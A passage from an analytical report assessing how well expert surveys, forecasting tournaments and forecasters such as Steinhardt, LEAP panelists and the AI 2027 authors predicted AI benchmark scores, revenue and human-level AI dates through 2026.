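Levermore then tested whether the experts would have done better if they had expected faster or slower progress. He multiplied and divided the number of years in every forecast by 1.2 and by 1.5, and rescored each version. The last column below comes from applying his stated rule to the published table.

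| Change to every forecast | Copy giving 0.21 | Copy giving 0.19 | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| No change | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The recalculated gaps are smaller than the ones he published, but the original forecasts are still the most accurate in every column. The experts' predictions of the overall pace of progress were therefore about right for these tasks. The magazine *Asterisk* also judged the survey's forecasts "just right".

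That is weaker praise than it sounds. The forecasts gave the tasks an average chance of 28%, which implies nine successes in 32. Giving every task that same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts, so by this measure their knowledge of individual tasks hardly helped them. Levermore was more impressed, because when he randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

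The experts had some idea of which tasks were easier. AI managed four of the eight tasks they had thought at least 50% likely, and six of the other 24. But they had expected about five successes in the first group and four in the second, so they overestimated AI's chances on the tasks they thought likely and underestimated them on the rest.

The four disappointments were winning at *StarCraft*, winning at *Angry Birds*, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry as well as a person. Respondents had given *Angry Birds* a 90% chance of being feasible by 2022. The six surprises were:

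- writing good Python code
- transcribing speech as well as people do
- making a video from a photograph
- answering open-ended questions well
- answering questions that nobody had yet answered
- explaining its own play in a game

The median respondent had given each of these six tasks an even chance of being achieved by 2026, so they came at least three years early. All but the video task involve language or code, while the late tasks were in games and robotics. The average error was near zero because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Anyone who used the survey to predict whether programmers or laundry workers would face automation first would have been badly misled.

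Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, a laboratory may have been able to build an excellent *Angry Birds* player but seen no reason to do so, in which case the task was feasible and Levermore's count is too low.

Respondents may also not have considered their forecasts carefully. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median date for a 50% chance of success was exactly ten years away. Thirteen of those had nearly identical answers, with a 10% chance after five years, 50% after ten, and 90% after 15 or 20. They included assembling any LEGO set, beating a person in a five-kilometre race, and producing a top-forty song. Respondents seem to have used ten years as a stock answer for anything that sounded difficult but possible. If those answers were well calibrated, AI should have managed seven or eight of the 15 tasks by 2026, and it had already managed six by February 2023.

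### What a moving date shows

The predicted wait for HLMI fell by 27 years over eight years, from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. This series therefore does not show the tendency of predictions to stay about twenty years away.

The change in the forecast date measures how much the progress between surveys surprised researchers as a group. If the 2016 respondents could have foreseen that eight years of progress would convince them of 2042, they should have given an earlier date in 2016. The change does not prove the earlier forecast wrong, because HLMI has not arrived. If it arrives in 2061, the 2016 respondents will have been closer than the 2024 respondents.

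Forecasters who respond fully to new evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates might mean that researchers react too slowly, and that the date will move earlier again. But this is weak evidence, because if each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

The forecast date moved most, by 12 years, between the second and third surveys. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the second ran from June to August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT may explain part of the change, but AI Impacts also went from two venues to six in 2023, so some of the difference may come from asking different kinds of researcher. The venues stayed the same for the 2024 survey, and the date still moved five years earlier.

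In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, or by 2025. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave it a 10% chance by 2027. The 10% date thus moved two years later while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier, and the gap between them shrank from 36 years to 20. Researchers had mostly stopped expecting a very long wait, but they were not much more inclined to expect HLMI within the decade.

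Most of the people in each survey were new, so changes between surveys could reflect researchers changing their minds or different researchers answering. In their 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by resurveying some of the 2016 respondents. Those respondents' combined 50% date for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of growing pessimism. It does count against the idea that researchers were steadily moving their dates earlier before 2022.

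The 2019 respondents also gave earlier dates than before for several near-term milestones. That is compatible with a later date for HLMI, because someone can be impressed by progress on a few tasks and still think the remaining ones are much harder. Researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time gave similar answers to the 2016 sample, and the 50% date across the whole survey was 2060. This date isn't strictly comparable with AI Impacts' dates, because Zhang and colleagues changed many questions and gave some people the looser definition of HLMI.

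### Why HLMI comes out 56 years before the automation of every job

In December 2024, the researchers' 50% date for HLMI was 2042, and their 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2098. These dates make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. The 50% date for full automation should therefore be no later than the one for HLMI.

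The post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered the question about HLMI and others the one about automation. The answers can therefore differ without any respondent contradicting themselves. But AI Impacts splits participants at random, so the two groups should hold similar beliefs, and most of the gap probably comes from how the questions are framed.

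The gap between the HLMI date and the date for full automation has been shrinking, from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% date for full automation of 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The HLMI date also moved earlier, but much more slowly. Either researchers are becoming more consistent, or there is less room for the dates to differ as both get closer to the present.

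In 2016, forecasts already differed depending on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. People who named a year gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The first group gave AI a 50% chance of producing a top-forty song within ten years, and the second group gave it 27.5%. AI Impacts had said that people consistently expect slower progress when they answer with probabilities. Levermore checked ten of the narrow tasks and found this pattern in five, no difference in three, and the reverse in two.

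This weakens his favourable score for the 2016 survey. He could score only the people who named years, because the others had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the first of those dates was not until 2026. Asking for probabilities tends to produce later forecasts, so the respondents he left out may turn out to have predicted dates that were too late for the tasks that came early, and to have done better on the tasks that came late.

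AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. Researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be far wrong, though their average could still be accurate if their errors cancel out. But if a question's wording pushes everyone who reads it towards a later date, averaging more answers doesn't remove that bias. AI Impacts therefore asks in several ways, publishes all the results, and says people should treat the dates as rough estimates.

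Under a looser definition, some researchers think human-level AI already exists. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is small and its respondents may be unusual. But the AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so a researcher could easily believe both that AGI is here and that HLMI is 16 years away.

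### A major mathematics problem, expected in about 2054

The AI Impacts surveys also ask about mathematics, and one of those forecasts may soon be tested. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem was about 2054. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 10% chance by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066, of doing a related task, which was to produce and prove new theorems good enough for the top journals.

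The experts on the LEAP panel were more optimistic. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked them about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Substantial help is much easier to achieve than an unaided solution, which may explain part of the difference from 2054. The experts disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting, one quarter put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

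In September 2026, an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, was announced. The problem is whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow always stay smooth in three dimensions or can break down. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of more than 260 young mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions, was about to go out when the news broke. Its organisers called the past couple of months "exhausting" for the field.

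OpenAI, which made the claim, published 722 more manuscripts in October from the same unreleased model. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without these proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the computer checked the statement they meant.

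It is too early to score the 2054 forecast, because the announcement is only a few weeks old. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so even a correct solution could not qualify before late 2028. People would also have to agree on how much of the work the AI did by itself.

If the solution holds up and the AI deserves the credit, it came 28 years before the median date researchers had given less than two years earlier. That would be a very large error in the date, but how surprised the researchers should be depends on the probability they gave to an early solution. The 2016 respondents' 10% and 50% dates for the related task were 40 years apart. A researcher with a similarly wide forecast in 2024 could have given 2054 as the median date and still put the chance of a solution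 by 2026 at several per cent, which would make the result a surprise of four or five bits.

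## How far off were the forecasting tournaments of 2019 to 2022?

Forecasting tournaments reward accurate forecasters, whereas AI Impacts pays the researchers it surveys the same whether or not their forecasts come true. Many tournament questions also resolve within a few years. Three tournaments between 2019 and 2022 included questions about AI. Forecasters in all three tended to underestimate the benchmark scores that AI systems would reach, and a few of their errors were huge. But some were also too optimistic about computing hardware, and others were far too optimistic about green technology.

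### Metaculus questions, from test scores to supercomputers

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes. It had 111 questions about outcomes six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

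To look for bias, Prieto took Metaculus's combined forecast for each question and found the percentile at which the true answer fell. If forecasters had given a 30% chance to slower progress than happened, the answer was at the 30th percentile. Answers to well-forecast questions should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a cluster near the top would mean that progress was often faster than forecasters expected. Across all 69 questions, Prieto could not detect any bias. But when he looked at each type of question separately, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

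The errors cancelled out, much as they did in the 2016 survey. Prieto doubts that all of the questions that weren't about test results measured AI progress, so the errors may not show that AI's wider effects lagged behind its performance on tests. Some of these questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Paper counts over half a year may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Eli Lifland, who came 15th in the tournament, writes in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he forgot about seasonal patterns when forecasting paper counts, and that the tournament seemed mostly to test how well people could extend trends.

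The forecasts were not very accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score that is higher for better forecasts and zero for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions. This comparison is loose, because an even spread is easier to beat when a question allows a needlessly wide range. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. Forecasts made longer before a question resolved were no less accurate, and questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts.

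The forecasters' ranges were also too narrow, at least on the low side. When they expected too much progress, the actual result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. If their ranges had been well calibrated, only one in five of those results would have fallen below the 10th percentile.

Before these results came in, a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which Prieto cites, had found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress. Their probabilities for 41 yes-or-no questions implied that about 17 developments would happen, and only 11 did. A result that low would have about a 2.5% chance if the questions were independent, but AI questions rarely are. Among 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than expected on eight and slower on eight. But 14 of the 16 answers fell outside the middle half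 of the forecast distribution, when about eight should have. This is better evidence of overconfidence than of a bias in either direction.

### A 38-point miss on MATH

The most famous miss came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up in 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. These were the results for 2022.

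| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, from school to professional exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did well on video and were slightly too optimistic about altered images. But the MATH and MMLU results were both above their 90% ranges, so they had given scores that high less than a 5% chance. Each result carried at least 4.3 bits of surprise. According to *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 blog post from Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20% on MATH.

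MATH is hard for people too. Its creators gave computer science students an hour to work on a sample of the problems without calculators, and the students scored between 40% and 90%. The best model scored about 7% when MATH came out in January 2021, and the benchmark's creators thought that bigger models alone would not do much better.

The size of the MATH error depended partly on luck. Planned Obsolescence notes that the paper on Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3%, came out on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The best published score before it was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. But the same forecasters had predicted 52% for June 2025, and Minerva almost reached that three years early, so the deadline can't explain the whole error.

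The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $20 per participant for each question. Hypermind also limited how wide a range they could enter. Lifland, who finished 70th out of 146, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result if the site had let him make it wider. For MATH he put that chance at only 10%. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Even with better pay and no limit on the range, they gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

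Steinhardt did no better than the forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised that they expected 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He believed most machine-learning researchers expected less progress than he did. However, hardly any of them had recorded a forecast, so the claim that experts did worse than the crowd that year is based mainly on his impression.

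### Better forecasts for 2023

For the next round, Steinhardt discussed the questions with his research group and published his own predictions in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). By 30 June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. He had therefore slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had.

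The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt said at the time that this was too low, because he thought combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. Hypermind accepted forecasts for another month after Steinhardt published his, but the actual score still fell far outside its final range.

Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether his forecast was right for the reasons he gave. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, including larger models and better ways of getting them to reason step by step. But he forgot that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. He may also have been lucky with the contest's rules. The paper that set the 69.6% record included another method that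 scored about ten points higher, but it did not count because it used training data the rules excluded.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Two benchmarks are limited evidence for this, particularly since there were almost no researchers' forecasts from the first year to compare with. Steinhardt suggests that effort explains some of the difference, because the expert opinions he remembered from the first year came from hallway conversations, while those from the second were formal forecasts with a little money at stake. People who choose to register forecasts may also be better at forecasting. The best forecasts came from the Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join.

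### Four AI results that surprised the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was larger and covered much more than AI. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions, many of them about threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages, and the institute gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

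By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI outcomes. QuALITY, the one benchmark not in Steinhardt's contest, tests understanding of long passages. The last two columns convert the probabilities into bits of surprise.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' surprise (bits) | Experts' surprise (bits) |
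|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both the superforecasters and Lifland had expected this to take longer. Lifland's median date for an AI gold medal was 2047 before Minerva. He then moved it to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

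The participants had some warning about MATH. In the first stage, around the time Minerva came out, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. They could revise this until the end of October, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Steinhardt found that they raised their forecasts, but he still thought the new ones were too low.

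The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. The outcomes are closely related, so the real evidence is much weaker, but it still favours the experts' view. The experts were also too pessimistic, though an event given a 25% chance should not be astonishing when it happens.

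### Who was more accurate overall?

The experts' lead disappears when all 38 questions are counted. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%.

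Both groups expected much faster progress in green technology than there was.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The forecasts for carbon capture were 32 and 60 times too high, so the superforecasters' low expectations for AI did not come from a general belief that technology moves slowly. The experts expected more than the superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The experts may have understood AI better or just been more optimistic about technology, and four AI outcomes are too few to tell which.

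Most individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. For example, a formula that always predicts no nuclear attack will be right in nearly every year, but it can't warn of an attack.

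The comparison covered every subject together, so it doesn't show that a simple trend line would have predicted the AI results. The best published MATH score barely moved between January 2021 and late June 2022, so extending that line would have missed Minerva. A line drawn after Minerva would have been very steep, and its prediction would have depended on how many earlier months it included.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the formula that assumed no change, but it did not beat the trend formula. Taking a median keeps a few wild guesses from skewing the result, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, such as underestimating the chance of Olympiad gold by 2025.

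### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the XPT's best near-term forecasters held different views about existential risk. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. If the most accurate quarter had been much more worried than everyone else, that would have been a reason to worry more.

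This was a weak test. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and AI, but a formula that assumed no change scored well across all 38, so a high score was not strong evidence of insight into those risks. If luck accounted for much of the difference in participants' scores, any real link would also have been hard to detect. Even a clear link might not have meant much, since people get little practice at long-range forecasting. Sempere points out that forecasters improve by making predictions, checking them and adjusting, and they can't do that many times with questions that take years to resolve.

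More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the surprise will be 6.6 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score only slightly better than the experts, because both groups expected that outcome.

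The XPT's forecasts of spending already looked doubtful in 2023. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. The post predicted that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while estimates from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, ranged from 34% to 91%. Over eight years, the superforecasters' rates would roughly double spending, while Epoch's would multiply it by 10 to 180.

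According to a reader who checked the tournament report and commented on the Planned Obsolescence post, the experts started with much higher figures for 2030. The experts lowered their figures after discussion with other participants, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. If the largest training run of 2030 costs billions, the discussion will have made the experts' forecast worse.

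## How well did people forecast 2025 and 2026?

Most forecasters in the tournaments of 2019 to 2022 expected lower benchmark scores than AI systems later achieved. By the end of 2024, some people had learned to expect much more. A group of 421 mostly optimistic forecasters predicted several of the main benchmark scores for 2025 quite accurately, but they expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies reached. Forecasts for the end of 2026 have mostly been too low so far. The biggest surprise may be the speed of AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, though outsiders can't see most of the evidence for it.

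### What 421 people expected from 2025

AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), respondents came through Twitter, the site's mailing list and personal contacts, so most of them probably already followed AI closely.

Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Of the respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The published researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed that winter gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The two groups may have been forecasting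 different things, because AI Digest's write-up limits HLMI to cognitive tasks, which would leave out robotics.

The starting values below are the ones that early respondents saw. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
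| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

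The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents' forecasts were 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low for OSWorld and 20 too low for Cybench. They were much more accurate than the forecasts in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, where the forecast for MATH was 38 points too low after one year.

The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, though, because the 40% median combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. By the end of 2024, a year before the deadline, the best score had already passed the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement. People who answered later gave much higher figures.

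The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain, because the question was about all seven of the benchmark's problems, but the 1.13 comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI thinks other models from late 2025 could have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low. Some respondents also can't have checked the highest possible score, since they predicted more than 1.82, the average of the maximum scores for the seven problems.

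The survey told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Many respondents also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model good at hacking contests might attract scrutiny. They were therefore partly predicting what companies would publish, and they overestimated the companies' reluctance.

They made the opposite mistake on SWE-bench Verified, where their forecasts were too high. Some argued that companies were tuning their models for that test and that scores would soon approach the maximum. The best model stopped at about 81%. It is unclear why, since the models Epoch AI has run solved 87% of the problems between them.

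People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The results therefore don't help much in deciding whose HLMI dates to trust.

### Why the revenue forecast was so low

Respondents expected the three companies' combined revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion. That baseline was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $6.4 billion between them. The outdated baseline explains part of the error, but applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives $22 billion, which is still more than $8 billion too low.

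Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which is lower when a company is growing. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, only two were clearly thinking of the whole year.

Much of the remaining error may come from treating the companies as one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. When a small company grows faster than a large one, their combined growth rate rises as the small company's share increases. Multiplying OpenAI's $5.5 billion by 3.5 and Anthropic's $0.9 billion by ten gives $28 billion, close to the actual total. These growth rates partly reflect what happened in 2025, so respondents couldn't have known them exactly. But the survey showed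 them that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024.

Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion, overestimating how much it would change. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and the share who mention computers or technology barely rose. A few respondents had predicted a share above 5%, some because they expected AI to disrupt the job market or alarm people about its safety.

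The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. But OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest had said it would treat the weapons question as ambiguous. Without that question the score is 0.14, which is good. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

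### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

LEAP's panel is less dominated by people who expect HLMI soon. Todd joined it in August 2025, a few months after publishing an article that argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he compared some of the panel's forecasts, and his own, with what had happened so far (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred.

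| Question for the end of 2026 | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% (September 2026) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | All three groups' averages well below Todd's | 23% | 53% (end of 2025) |
| 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May 2026) |
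| Annualised AI revenue | Superforecasters $90 billion, for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion, for frontier companies | $100 billion, for OpenAI and Anthropic (July 2026) |

The benchmark forecasts were the least accurate. Todd expected the top FrontierMath score to reach 97% only in 2030, but it was almost there by September 2026. Epoch corrected many of the benchmark's problems in June 2026, so scores from before and after may not be strictly comparable. However, the top score on the uncorrected problems had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, passing his 32% forecast a year early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, each group's average forecast was at least 30 points too low with a year still to go.

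The time-horizon forecasts were not as bad as Todd suggests. He writes that most people expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it had already done so in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR added Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours 6 minutes, on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Mythos exceeded the public's median forecast but not the experts' or the superforecasters'. Those two medians will probably still prove too low, since more than seven months of the year remained after Mythos was added.

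Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months, while Todd's six hours would mean doubling about every four. Todd says his earlier forecasts were too low because he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also says he misjudged how scores rise, and now thinks of an increase from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

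The time-horizon results also don't fit Todd's ranking of the groups. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2026 was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Superforecasters didn't expect the slowest progress on everything, though they may have done worst on the mathematics and programming questions.

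Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue, which would have to more than double again between July and December to reach $225 billion. He didn't expect large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been any. Most of the panel's other misses that he discusses were underestimates. For example, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

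LEAP's panelists have slightly raised their estimates of how important AI will be. In mid-2025, and again about nine months later, LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these panelists gave a second answer within one point of their first.

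### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies fully automate coding and then build superintelligence over the course of 2027. It was one of the most aggressive forecasts of its time, and it made many checkable predictions about 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked them in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

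A pace of 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. One way to calculate the pace is to divide the time the scenario took to reach some level by the time the world took. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out, and the scenario had company valuations reaching $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure the pace was about a third.

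Other measures gave very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
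- The boost that AI gave to AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had decided that it was smaller in early 2025 than they first thought.

The overall figure depends on how these results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and got between 58% and 66%, depending on which average they used. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they considered that method worse.

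Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 also held up. It correctly predicted that AI agents for everyday tasks would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming. But the authors had also predicted that people would use agents through workplace chat programs such as Slack, and they conceded that this hadn't happened much.

By July 2026 the authors had raised their estimate of the pace of progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace after a preliminary analysis, and Todd cites a later update that put it between 70% and 90%. An event the scenario placed two years after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the pace, 32 at 75%, and 27 at 90%. Revenue has moved far ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

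The authors chose how to grade their own work, but they published a spreadsheet of their predictions and results, so others can check it. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, with earlier dates than their median forecast. A pace below 100% therefore doesn't mean that events surprised them.

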